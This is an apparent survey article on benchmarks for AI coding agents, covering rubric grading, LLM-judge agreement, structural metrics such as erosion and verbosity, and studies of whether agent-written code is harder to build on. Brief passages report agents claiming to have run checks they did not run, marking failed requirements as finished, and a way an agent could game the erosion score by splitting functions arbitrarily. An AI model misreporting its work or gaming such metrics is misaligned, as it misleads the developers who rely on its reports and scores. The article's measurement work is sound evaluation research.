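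SWE-CoWork uses hidden tests to decide the score, so it does not grade taste. The two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the tests that check for the requested changes, but Cornelißen reports that they fully completed only 7 and 8 of the 101 assignments.

A drop like that is expected when an agent must meet several requirements to complete an assignment. If an assignment had six independent requirements and an agent met each one 63% of the time, it would meet all six only 6% of the time (0.63⁶). When Xuan gave GPT-6 Astra the complete requirements at the start, its test pass rate rose by about 16 points, to roughly 79%. The same arithmetic would then predict that it completes about 24% of assignments (0.79⁶), but the number of completed assignments did not change. Most assignments seem to contain some part that the agent gets wrong even with the complete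 requirements, though overly narrow tests could produce the same pattern.

Records of the runs show that Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held, partly because it did not follow up when a colleague put off answering. Of the requirements that agents reported as finished, 31% failed their tests. Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, notes that a simulated company cannot show how often agents would fail with real colleagues and deadlines.

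*sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres et al., 2026), a benchmark from Surge AI, applies written criteria to everything the agent did, not just its patch. Senior engineers wrote its 60 tasks, 38 of which are set in private production code. A typical request is "Can we safely cache this?", and sometimes the right response is to write no code. The grader reads the full record of the run and the agent's final report, so an agent can fail for claiming to have run a check that it didn't. Of the 374 criteria that can cause an attempt to fail, 54% are about something other than whether the code works.

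### Refactoring, where tests help least

Refactoring means reorganizing code without changing what it does. Ordinary tests are a poor measure of it because they check what the code does, so an agent that changed nothing would pass all the existing tests.

SWE Atlas has 284 tasks, of which 70 involve refactoring and the rest involve answering questions about a codebase or writing tests. The refactoring tasks have an average of 18 tests and 17 written criteria each. An agent passes a refactoring task if no test fails and an LLM judge finds that the patch meets every mandatory criterion. Criteria about documentation are optional.

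One task comes from k6, a tool that tests how websites cope with heavy traffic. The agent has to move some data-collection code from one package into a new one that other parts of k6 can share. The tests listed for the task exercise the new package, so an agent could probably pass them by copying the code and leaving the original in place. Programmers would then have to make every later fix in both copies. To prevent this, the criteria require the agent to delete the old definitions and have the old package call the new one.

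Some of the 18 criteria in this rubric only repeat what the tests check. Several require the new package to provide a particular function, and the tests already call some of those functions.

Raghavendra and colleagues found that every model they compared would pass 60–80% of the refactoring tasks if graded on tests alone. The models met all the mandatory criteria less often, by roughly 15 to 40 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code had the best result on tests and criteria together, at 48.6%. The same model scored 38.6% in a minimal harness.

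Agents usually fail by stopping too early. *SWE Atlas is Complete* (Siegel, 2026) lists the common faults as remaining calls to the old code, leftover unused code and broken edge cases. In another k6 task, the instructions were to replace two old methods with a new one and delete what was no longer needed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the new method but left the old ones in place. A hidden test still caught this patch because the new method also failed to reuse a stored result.

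Moving code to a better place was the easiest kind of refactoring, and the top four agents passed 57–67% of those tasks. Breaking up a large component was harder. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 passed about half of these tasks, compared with 34% for older models. Siegel reports that the pass rate of Claude Opus models on a sample of 30 refactoring tasks rose from under 20% to about 45% in eight months.

### How reliable LLM judges are

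The measurements from SWE Atlas and sudo L7 address only cases where an LLM judge misapplies a criterion, so they would not catch a bad criterion that the judge applies faithfully.

Raghavendra and colleagues had people and three models grade the same 200 criteria. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two graders agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. Kappa with the human graders was 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.5. If half the criteria were met, a kappa of 0.88 would mean agreement on about 94% of verdicts.

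Heiner and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 as the judge for all their results. In this comparison it had graded some of its own work, since the 200 verdicts covered responses by Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. They cite research showing that LLM judges can favor their own output. The verdicts also covered all three kinds of task, so only some concerned refactoring.

Opus 4.5 graded 30 answers about codebases five times each and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of the criteria. That consistency doesn't show that the verdicts were correct. Three newer judges agreed less well with one another, with kappas of 0.74 to 0.84, so the choice of judge affects the scores. Raghavendra and colleagues advise developers to compare models only under the same version of the same judge.

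In the sudo L7 study, three candidate judges each agreed with an engineer on 85–86% of verdicts. Two engineers agreed with each other about as often, so a judge had little room to do better. However, the published scores came from a different grader, GPT-6 Sol, which Surge AI picked after an internal comparison using the same human verdicts.

The lower agreement on sudo L7 probably has a lot to do with the criteria. The SWE Atlas prompt tells the judge to decide only whether the patch does what the criterion describes, not to assess quality. Checking whether a patch deleted a named method is close to a text search. Deciding whether an agent questioned a flawed assumption, or whether code is idiomatic, takes more interpretation. FrontierCode leaves questions like the second to its judge, so the high kappas from SWE Atlas may not carry over to it.

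Small error rates also add up when one failed criterion fails the whole patch, so agreement on 94% of criteria does not mean that the judge grades 94% of patches correctly. Suppose a perfect patch has to meet 15 mandatory criteria and the judge wrongly fails each one with probability e. If the errors are independent, the patch passes with probability (1 − e)¹⁵, which is 86% if e is 1% but only 40% if e is 6%. The true loss is probably smaller, because errors tend to cluster on a few ambiguous criteria.

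FrontierCode avoids some of this by using a judge only where a test or command is not enough. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer errors than other benchmarks, based on Cognition's own analysis of agents' runs. They describe the figure in one place as a reduction in false positives compared with SWE-bench Pro and in another as a reduction in all misclassifications compared with other leading benchmarks, so it is unclear what it measures.

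### Whose taste the criteria encode

Lu and colleagues say that maintainers would approve any patch that satisfies their criteria. METR's results are a reason for caution, since maintainers reviewing blind accepted only 68% of the human patches that their own projects had already merged. A rubric removes this variation by applying one maintainer's view, as edited by Cognition's reviewers, every time. One could test Lu and colleagues' claim directly by showing maintainers a mix of patches without their scores and checking whether they merge the ones that clear every blocker.

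The criteria may also be stricter than the projects' own standards. In 80% of version 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, up from 60% in the first version. Cognition says its audits often found subtle edge cases in the merged code, including one security hole that it reported to the maintainers. Fixing such faults improves the reference solutions, but it also means that some patches could score zero for faults the project's maintainers once merged.

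Rankings differ between benchmarks written by different authors. Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by only 2.7 points on FrontierCode 2.0, but by 15 points on sudo L7 (46.1% to 31.1%). Grok 4.7 is third among the eight models that Cognition lists for version 2.0, but ties for sixteenth of 19 on sudo L7. Differences in tasks and harnesses explain some of this. Surge AI also built each sudo L7 task around a place where some frontier model had failed, which could lower the scores of whichever models it happened to try. The judge is an OpenAI model, so favoritism is unlikely to explain the Claude models' lead.

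Cognition has a commercial interest in the results because it sells Devin and trains its own models. In September 2026, it advertised its SWE-2 model as scoring within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode 1.1 at 64% lower cost. Customers cannot inspect the private tasks to check whether they suit SWE-2.

The published scores offer a partial check on whether the benchmark favors Cognition's own model, SWE-2, which Cognition made by training Kimi K3 further. If Cognition had tuned SWE-2 to the tasks in version 1.1, its lead over Kimi K3 should have shrunk on the new tasks in version 2.0, but it grew from 5.8 points to 6.2. Cognition also published a table in which SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth. Neither fact rules out a bias shared by both versions, since Cognition set the standards for each.

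Scale AI published the SWE Atlas tasks, criteria and judge prompts, so anyone can dispute a criterion or rerun the grading. Developers can also train models on this material. Raghavendra and colleagues found no clear sign that models had memorized the refactoring solutions. Passing patches overlapped with the reference solution's added lines by an average of 51% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 35% for GPT-5.4. The researchers warn that future models may overfit to the wording of the criteria.

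Even a large rubric may give little weight to choices like those in the date example. In sudo L7, 106 of the 1,287 criteria concern practical judgment, such as reusing existing code and avoiding needless complexity. Only 14 of those can cause an attempt to fail, and they appear in 7 of the 60 tasks.

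## Measuring code structure, once and over repeated changes

A program can calculate a structural metric from the code alone, using the same formula on any project, whereas written criteria need an expert for every task. Engineers have used such metrics since the 1970s to estimate maintainability. Researchers now apply them to agents' code, both to single changes and to programs that an agent extends many times.

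### Four classical metrics

Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976, measures the number of independent paths through a function. In ordinary code it equals one plus the number of points where the program can go either of two ways. Here is an invented version of the hand-written date parser:

```python
def parse_timestamp(text):
    text = text.strip()
    if text.endswith("Z"):
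        text = text[:-1] + "+00:00"
    for layout in LAYOUTS:
        match = layout.match(text)
        if match:
            return build_date(match)
    raise ValueError(text)
```

The two `if` lines and the loop are decision points, so the complexity is 3 + 1 = 4. Many tools treat anything above 10 as high.

The count ignores how hard each path is to follow. A function that converts month names to numbers with twelve separate `if` statements has a complexity of 13 but is easy to read. Three nested loops have a complexity of only 4 but may take much longer to understand. Cognitive complexity, a later metric, adds penalties for nesting. Neither metric measures whether the function is needed, so the parser above gets the same score whether or not dateutil is already in the manifest.

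Duplication is the share of lines that repeat other lines in the project. Each copy, or clone, is another place where someone has to fix the same bug. Detectors can often match clones even if the variable names differ, but they compare the project only with itself, so they would not detect that the parser repeats work dateutil already does.

A code smell is a pattern, such as a very long function or a class that does too much, that often accompanies a deeper problem. Tools find smells by matching rules against the code. One rule flags `a < b and b < c`, because Python allows the shorter `a < b < c`. A tool can check thousands of lines in seconds, but many of the smells it finds do almost no harm, and no rule of this kind detects a badly chosen design.

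The maintainability index combines several measures into one score, with higher values meaning more maintainable code. A common form is

MI = 171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 CC − 16.2 ln LOC,

where CC is cyclomatic complexity, LOC is the number of lines and V is Halstead volume, which grows with the number of operators, variables and constants. Doubling the number of lines lowers the index by 16.2 × ln 2, or about 11 points, even before V changes. It would take about 49 extra branches to lower it as much through CC. The index therefore mostly measures length, and someone could raise it by dividing a file in two.

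Studies of AI-written code still rely on these measures. The review *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026) describes several studies that applied Halstead's measures, cyclomatic complexity or cognitive complexity to code from ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. But *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (2026) cautions that nobody has validated cyclomatic complexity as a measure of maintainability, and that how well structural metrics predict defects or maintenance effort varies widely between languages and studies.

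### Needle in the Repo

*Needle in the Repo* (NITR; Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate structural check for each task rather than one formula for all of them. NITR has 21 small C++ projects, called probes. Each is built around one of nine pressures on maintainability, such as the need to reuse existing code or keep a small change in one place. The probes are designed to allow both a shortcut that would pass the tests and a better-structured solution. Ten probes require a single change, and the other 11 require a sequence of changes, each made to the code from the previous step. An attempt succeeds only if the final code passes both hidden tests and a hidden structural check.

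One probe starts with a function called `add` that many parts of the project use. The agent has to make it work for ordinary integers, then for two kinds of decimal number, then for very large integers, without editing the code that calls it. Of 23 configurations (each a model used either in an agent or directly), 17 wrote a separate copy of the function for each type of number. Their code passed every test but failed the structural check, which requires one generic definition and allows at most one type-specific version. Five configurations passed both the tests and the structural check.

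Each new type of number needs another copy, whereas a generic definition (a template in C++) would need no change. But some engineers would defend the copies here, because each takes one line and the template would also accept unrequested types, such as text strings, which it would join end to end. A structural check, like a maintainer's rubric, reflects its author's view of good design.

The 23 configurations made 483 attempts in all:

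| | Passed the structural check | Failed the structural check |
|---|---|---|
| **Passed the tests** | 36.2% | 13.3% |
| **Failed the tests** | 31.5% | 10.4% |

The remaining 8.7% did not compile. Of all attempts, 49.5% passed the tests and 67.7% passed the structural check. About 73% of the attempts that passed the tests also passed the structural check, compared with 75% of those that compiled but failed the tests. In this set, passing the tests did not predict better structure. One possible reason is that an incomplete change may leave the original structure intact.

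Sixty-four attempts (13.3%) passed the tests but had poor structure, and 48 of them came from three of the 21 probes. A different choice of probes could have given a very different figure.

Configurations succeeded on 53.5% of the single-change probes but only 20.6% of the multi-step ones. They did worst on what Zhu and colleagues call dependency control, which concerns whether parts of a project rely on one another unnecessarily, not whether it uses outside packages. Only 2 of 46 attempts succeeded, but just two probes test it.

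No configuration solved five of the probes. These may be hard, but some checks could also reject good solutions or miss bad ones. In one probe, the agent has to add a new way to type in search filters and is supposed to reuse the project's existing validation code. Part of the check searches for `std::stoi`, a C++ function that reads a number from text, as a sign that the agent wrote its own validation. An agent could write its own validation with a different function and still pass that part. Another check looks for a new type whose name fits the project's pattern, such as SortView. Zhu and colleagues say this tests structure, not naming, but it carries some of the same risk as the pylint test that required a function called get_annotation. They reduced the risk by trying each check on good solutions, shortcuts and near misses.

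The agents could read files but could not compile the code or run anything, which probably explains some of the attempts that did not compile. Even so, models used with an agent averaged 45.0%, compared with 28.2% for models used directly. The best two, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 with their agents, solved 12 of 21 probes.

### A program that the agent has to keep extending

NITR checks structure only at the end of each probe. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tracks structure as a program grows, using 36 problems with a total of 196 checkpoints (the first version had 20 problems and 93 checkpoints). At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it receives a changed specification and its own earlier code, but no record of the earlier conversation.

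In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. The requirements arrive in this order:

1. Search Python files for exact text or simple patterns.
2. Support JavaScript and C++ as well.
3. Find code by its structure, with placeholders for parts that vary.
4. Add more selective rules and automatic fixes.
5. Support Go, Rust and Java.

An agent that builds assumptions about Python into the first version has to rewrite that code at the second checkpoint and possibly again at the fifth. The agent never sees the tests. The specification describes only the program's inputs and outputs, so the agent chooses the internal design.

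Orlanski and colleagues report two main pass rates. A checkpoint passes strictly if the code passes all its tests, including those from earlier checkpoints. It passes in isolation if the code passes the tests for that checkpoint alone. Under the strict rule, an early mistake that the agent never repairs can cause every later checkpoint to fail.

### Calculating erosion and verbosity

Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complex. Each function f has a mass that depends on its cyclomatic complexity, CC, and its number of lines of source code, SLOC:

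mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

Erosion = (total mass of functions with CC > 10) / (total mass of all functions)

The square root limits the influence of length, so that a long but simple function does not dominate.

Suppose a program consists of `parse_timestamp`, which has 9 lines and a complexity of 4, and a report function, which has 16 lines and a complexity of 6. Their masses are 4 × √9 = 12 and 6 × √16 = 24. Neither function exceeds the threshold, so erosion is 0.

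The next specification adds week dates and day-of-year dates. The agent handles them with eight more branches inside `parse_timestamp`, which grows to 36 lines and a complexity of 12. Its mass is now 12 × 6 = 72, and erosion is 72 / (72 + 24) = 0.75.

The agent could instead have put the new formats in two new functions, each with four branches and 16 lines. Each would have a complexity of 5 and a mass of 5 × 4 = 20. The program's total mass would be 12 + 24 + 20 + 20 = 76. No function would exceed the threshold, so erosion would have stayed at 0.

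Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

Verbosity = |flagged lines ∪ clone lines| / LOC

A line is flagged if it matches any of the 137 rules for wasteful Python that Orlanski and colleagues wrote for the pattern-matching tool AST-Grep. A line that is both flagged and duplicated counts once. If an 80-line program has 12 flagged lines and 16 duplicated lines, and 4 lines are both, its verbosity is (12 + 16 − 4) / 80 = 0.30.

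### How agents' programs changed

None of the 15 models in the paper solved a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing 14.8% of checkpoints strictly and 28.1% in isolation.

Erosion rose during 77% of runs and verbosity during 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 at the first checkpoint to 23.7 at the last. Duplication nearly doubled while the density of flagged patterns barely changed, so the growth in verbosity came mostly from copying. In *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, Orlanski also describes agents copying and pasting code where a programmer would reorganize it.

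In the clearest case, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a command-line tool called forge over eight checkpoints. The tool's main function grew from 38 lines to 240, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. By the formula above, the function's mass rose about eighteenfold. The first version used a standard Python library to read command-line options. The last version read them with its own code, which had two nearly identical branches for each of seven options and no shared helper, so a new option would need two more branches.

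### Comparison with human projects

Orlanski and colleagues applied the same two formulas to 473 open-source Python repositories and to as many as 30 commits (saved changes) from each repository's history.

| | Agents' programs | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share in which erosion rose over time | 77% | 53% |
| Share in which verbosity rose over time | 75.5% | 68% |

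Human projects also tend to become more verbose, so agents differ from them on this measure mainly in how much and how fast verbosity grows. Agents' erosion rose about five times as fast per checkpoint as the human repositories' did per sampled commit, and their verbosity about seven times as fast. These rates are hard to compare because a checkpoint adds a feature to a small, new program, where one large function can change the average a lot. The same function would barely change the average in a project with a million lines.

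The agents also had no reason to work on structure, because the standard prompt required only a program that "100% solves the specification." A human contractor given the same instructions might write similar code.

### What better prompts changed

Orlanski and colleagues tried two other prompts on three models. The "anti-slop" prompt asks for clean code and lists things to avoid, including huge functions, heavy nesting, long chains of `if` and `else`, and variables used only once. The arrows show the change from the standard prompt to this one.

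| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints passed strictly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% |

With this prompt, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had lower average erosion than the human repositories. The doubling in the main comparison therefore applies to agents that were not asked to write clean code, and does not show a fixed limit on the quality of their code.

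With the prompts, code started out cleaner but usually got worse at about the same rate as without them. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt ended with better code than it started with. The other prompt, which told agents to plan first and refactor at the end, reduced erosion and verbosity less than the anti-slop prompt did. The two prompts raised the cost per checkpoint by an average of 12.1%.

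Strict pass rates fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points with the anti-slop prompt and 3.6 with the planning prompt. This is weak evidence for Orlanski and colleagues' interpretation that the prompts trade correctness for quality. GPT-5.5's drop from 14.8% to 9.2% is a difference of 11 checkpoints. A few early mistakes could account for all 11, since each problem has three to eight checkpoints and a mistake in one can carry over to later ones.

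Agents may also write better-structured code when they are shown these measurements. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026), a program measured the complexity of the functions an agent had just changed and reported it to the agent before the next turn. With this feedback, the agents produced less eroded code that was no less correct.

### Scores of late-2026 models

The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page includes newer models, some of them at two levels of reasoning effort.

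| Model and effort | Strict | In isolation | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 29.1% | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, medium | 14.8% | 29.1% | 0.70 | 0.22 | $0.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
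| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |
| GPT-5.5, high (for comparison) | 14.8% | 28.1% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |

The best strict score is only 1.5 points, or three checkpoints, above GPT-5.5's. Models that pass most tasks on older benchmarks rarely keep a program fully correct as it grows.

Verbosity has improved more clearly than erosion. At its highest effort, GPT-6 Astra's verbosity was below the human average of 0.19, but every run in the table had erosion above the human average of 0.34. Both GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 had less erosion at higher effort, and for Opus 5.5 the difference was about as large as the effect of the anti-slop prompt on the older models. Higher effort did not improve correctness much. Opus 5.5 passed slightly fewer checkpoints at the higher setting and cost about four times as much.

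The verbosity figures should be read with some caution. The page lists 341 patterns, while the paper has 137 rules. The page also has a separate column for the percentage of flagged lines, with values above 80%. That is impossible if verbosity includes those lines and is only 16%, so the column must measure something else despite its label.

### SWE-CI and EvoScore

A benchmark can also test whether an agent keeps succeeding as the code changes, without examining the code's structure. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) built the 100 tasks in *SWE-CI* from the histories of 68 Python repositories. Each task has a starting version of the project and a target version, on average 233 days and 71 commits apart.

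Two agents, usually running the same model, work towards the target version in up to 20 rounds, without repeating those 71 commits. The "architect" reads the tests that the target version passes and the current code fails, and writes up to five requirements. The "programmer" changes the code to meet them. An outside program runs the tests, and the next round starts from the changed code.

Let n(c) be the number of tests that code c passes, with c₀ the starting version and c\* the target. Chen and colleagues measure progress by the normalized change a(c):

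- If n(c) ≥ n(c₀), then a(c) = (n(c) − n(c₀)) / (n(c\*) − n(c₀)).
- If n(c) < n(c₀), then a(c) = (n(c) − n(c₀)) / n(c₀).

A score of 1 means the code passes as many tests as the target, 0 means no net progress, and −1 means it fails every test. If the starting version passes 100 tests and the target passes 150, passing 110 gives 10/50 = 0.2. Passing 90 gives −10/100 = −0.1, so a net loss of ten tests counts half as much here as a net gain of ten.

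EvoScore is a weighted average of a(c) over N rounds:

e = Σ γⁱa(cᵢ) / Σ γⁱ, for i = 1 to N.

All rounds count equally when γ = 1, and later rounds count more when γ is larger. Suppose that one agent passes 110, 120 and 130 tests in successive rounds, while another passes 130, 120 and 110. With γ = 1, both score 0.40. With γ = 2, the weights are 2, 4 and 8, so the improving agent scores 0.49 and the declining one 0.31.

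Chen and colleagues tested 20 models. Each company's newer models always scored higher than its older ones, and the Claude Opus models led throughout. As γ increased, GPT, DeepSeek and MiniMax models fell in the rankings, while Kimi, GLM and Qwen models rose.

A regression happens when a change breaks a test that used to pass. Most models avoided regressions in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two, both versions of Claude Opus, avoided them in more than half. Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models, which is too close to an even split to show much of a pattern. The programmer was not allowed to run tests, so an agent in ordinary use might catch many of these mistakes before submitting its work.

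### Reading the code or waiting for the consequences

SlopCodeBench measures maintainability from the code itself, whereas EvoScore infers it from test results after later changes. The rationale for EvoScore is that poor structure should make later changes fail, and these failures reflect the harm to a project more directly than the number of branches in the code does.

But later changes can fail for many other reasons. The agent may be weak, the remaining requirements may be the hardest ones, or an earlier bug may still be there. Chen and colleagues found that most progress came in the first few rounds, as one would expect if agents finish the easy work first. The EvoScore ranking also largely matches the ranking by share of tasks fully solved at the end. This supports using EvoScore to measure long-term success, but gives little reason to think it isolates maintainability.

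SWE-CI also starts from code that people designed. Orlanski and colleagues object that an agent in such a benchmark never has to deal with the consequences of its own early design decisions, and that the tests used to write the requirements may hint at the design. SlopCodeBench avoids both problems, but its small new programs have little in common with an old codebase that many people share.

Chen and colleagues examined structure as a side question, comparing agents' code with the human version on tasks the agents had solved. On Pylint's score for conventions such as naming and line length, code from 15 of the 20 models did better than the human code. On the maintainability index, code from all 20 did worse, even though their patches changed fewer lines. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' code is tidy on the surface but too complex underneath, and that the extra lines in the human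 code make it better organized. They may be right, but the index depends heavily on length, so if they calculated it file by file, the human code could also have scored better simply because it was spread over more files.

### Gaming and false alarms

An agent can improve a structural score without improving the code. In the date example, the longer version of `parse_timestamp` had a complexity of 12 and gave the program an erosion of 0.75. If the agent cut the function in half at an arbitrary line and called the second half from the first, the two parts might have complexities of 7 and 6. Erosion would drop to 0, although a reader would have to follow the same logic across two functions. The anti-slop prompt discourages trivial wrappers and large numbers of helper functions, but the erosion formula doesn't penalize this kind of split.

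Orlanski and colleagues did not show agents their erosion and verbosity scores, so the agents probably did little to game them deliberately. That could change if developers train models on such scores or show them to agents during the work, as in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*. EvoScore is harder to game by moving code around, because doing so does not make a failing test pass.

Code can also score badly without being badly designed. Hugging Face's widely used transformers library has a verbosity of 0.45, about the same as the average program written by an agent. Its duplication comes largely from giving each family of models its own file, which makes some fixes more laborious but lets a programmer change one model without touching the others. SciPy, a mature scientific library, has an erosion of 0.44, and repositories with at least 10,000 stars average 0.37, slightly more than hobby projects at 0.33.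 If high erosion were as harmful as it sounds, one might expect the most successful projects to have less of it.

The scores also depend on definitions and problem sets that are still changing. In early SlopCodeBench results, Orlanski reported lower erosion for Claude Opus 4.6 (0.44) than for Opus 4.5 (0.49). In the current paper, Opus 4.6 has the higher erosion (0.75 against 0.70), and its verbosity is 0.44 instead of 0.97. Even on the current problem set, GPT-5.5's verbosity rose from 0.27 to 0.32 between versions of the Snorkel AI leaderboard, for what appears to be the same run.

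It is harder to tell whether erosion does any harm. In SlopCodeBench, erosion had almost no correlation (−0.018) with whether the agent passed the next checkpoint. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found no structural property that predicted when an agent's earlier code would make its next task fail.

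## Whether agent-written code is harder to build on

A direct way to measure maintainability is to give an agent the same task twice, starting once from human-written code and once from agent-written code. The agent and the tests also stay the same, so any difference in success comes from the starting code or from chance.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, built such pairs from existing benchmarks with a framework called CodeThread. For each benchmark task, they did the following:

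1. They deleted the bodies of the functions that the task targets, but kept the functions' names and parameters.
2. A language model described the missing functionality, and an agent wrote new bodies from the description.
3. They kept the agent's version only if it passed every PASS_TO_PASS test and still failed every FAIL_TO_PASS test, so that the benchmark's original issue remained to be solved.
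4. The agent then worked on that issue twice, once with the human functions and once with its own. The benchmark's hidden tests graded both attempts.

The third step slightly favors human code because it excludes tasks where the human function contained the bug described in the issue and the agent wrote the function correctly.

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual, SWE-bench Pro and FeatBench, a set of feature requests. Together they had 1,377 suitable tasks in 10 programming languages. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5 all used the same harness, SWE-Agent.

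### How often the human code was the better start

The table shows how many percentage points each model's success rate changed when the model started from its own code instead of human code. It covers only the tasks that remained after the third step for all four models. The task counts are inferred from the published percentages.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
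|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Agents did better from the human start in 12 of the 16 comparisons, worse in three and equally well in one. The Multilingual and FeatBench rows are nearly uninformative, because every gap on Multilingual is a single task and the largest gap on FeatBench is two tasks.

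The largest gap was for GLM 4.7, whose success rate fell by 13.1 percentage points, from 45.2% to 32.0%. That is a relative drop of 29%, though Patel and colleagues describe it as a drop of 13.1%. They ran each model once per starting point and give no confidence intervals for the gaps. If the two starting points led to different outcomes on a quarter of the 259 tasks, the standard error would be about 3 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But because this is the largest of 16 gaps, luck probably inflated it somewhat. On the 397 Pro tasks available for GLM 4.7 alone, the gap was 11.1 points.

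The pooled results are more reliable. Over roughly 2,500 pairs of attempts, the two starts gave different outcomes in 454 cases. The human start did better in about 292 of them and the agent start in 162, a net difference of about 5 percentage points. If only chance were involved, these cases should split about evenly. A split this uneven would be unlikely even if the four models' results on each task were counted as a single observation.

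The average gap was 8.2 points for refactoring, 6.3 for new features and 4.1 for bug fixes.

### What the standard metrics did not explain

To find out why the human start won more often, Patel and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 405 of the 454 cases. The model predicts which start won from differences between the agent's version and the human one in several properties of the code, including cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity, Halstead volume and the number of lines.

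None of the four metrics helped predict the winner when applied to the first-step code. Their odds ratios ranged from 0.92 to 1.03, where 1 means no relationship. The intervals were wide (0.53 to 1.61 for cyclomatic complexity), so a moderate effect is still possible.

A difference in how the code checks its inputs or handles errors was more informative. When the agent's first-step code differed from the human code in this way, the odds that the human start won were 1.83 times as high (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92). The human start also won more often on easier tasks, and when the agent's second patch was longer on its own code than on the human code. Together, all the properties explained only a small part of the variation.

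A language model labeled these differences in behavior. A human auditor checked 50 labels and confirmed that 48 correctly separated input or error handling from everything else. A language model was also used to trace failures to these differences, in 262 cases where only the human start succeeded and the agent's first-step code diverged from the human version. It linked the divergence to the failing test in 54 cases (20.6%) and classified the failure as unrelated in 195. Patel and colleagues report no human check of those links.

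They do present five cases in detail. In one, the human-written function rejects a call with two list arguments, while the agent's version accepts it and builds a result. The agent's second patch edits a different function, and a test that expects the rejection fails. In another, the agent adds a "disabled" property to an option in a web interface, so clicking the option no longer opens a dialog box. It then gives a new option the same property, and all nine follow-up tests fail.

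In both cases the agent's first version passed the existing tests but behaved differently from the human version. Part of CodeThread's gap therefore comes from faults that the tests missed.

### Starting from code that already fails

Pan and colleagues included cases where the starting code was broken in their comparison. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three tasks from the histories of 50 Python projects. The agent does the second and third tasks twice, once on top of the developers' earlier patches and once on top of its own. They tested five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which produced 1,996 pairs of runs.

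| State of the agent's own starting code | Pairs | Change in new tasks solved | New task solved and earlier tests pass, from developers' code | The same, from the agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | −5.6 points | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 points | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 points | 54.3% | 56.6% |

The 5.6-point drop has a 95% interval of 4.1 to 7.2 points, and all ten combinations of system and model solved fewer new tasks when building on their own code. On the first task of each sequence, where both runs started from identical code, the own-code run scored 1.8 points higher. Random variation between runs is therefore unlikely to explain the drop.

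When agents built on their own earlier code, 68% of the starting points already failed earlier tests. This figure does not measure how often agents damage working code, because a task that was never solved also counts as an inherited failure from then on, and the systems solved only 14–53% of the first tasks in these runs. In 28% of the failing cases, the agent had produced no valid change. Another 26% involved missing names or mismatched function signatures, and some of these may have failed because the hidden tests expect the names and signatures the developers chose. The agents also could not run the tests for earlier tasks, which a real project would normally keep in its test suite.

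The 1.9% figure needs similar caution, because an inherited failure that the agent wasn't asked to repair counts against it even if it solves the new task. The 7.6-point drop on the new task is better evidence of harm. The drop was still 4.4 points when the inherited code had no missing names or mismatched signatures and ran, but gave wrong results.

For example, the first task in unidiff, a library that reads patches, was to add a function that reads a patch from a string. The agent split the string into lines in a way that dropped the line endings, and the hidden tests failed. The next task was to let another part of the library accept strings. The agent solved it when starting from the developers' code, but when starting from its own code, it copied the faulty line-splitting and failed again.

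### Hidden breakage or confusing design

Agent code could be a worse starting point because it contains unnoticed faults, or because it works but is hard to understand and change. The two explanations lead to different predictions.

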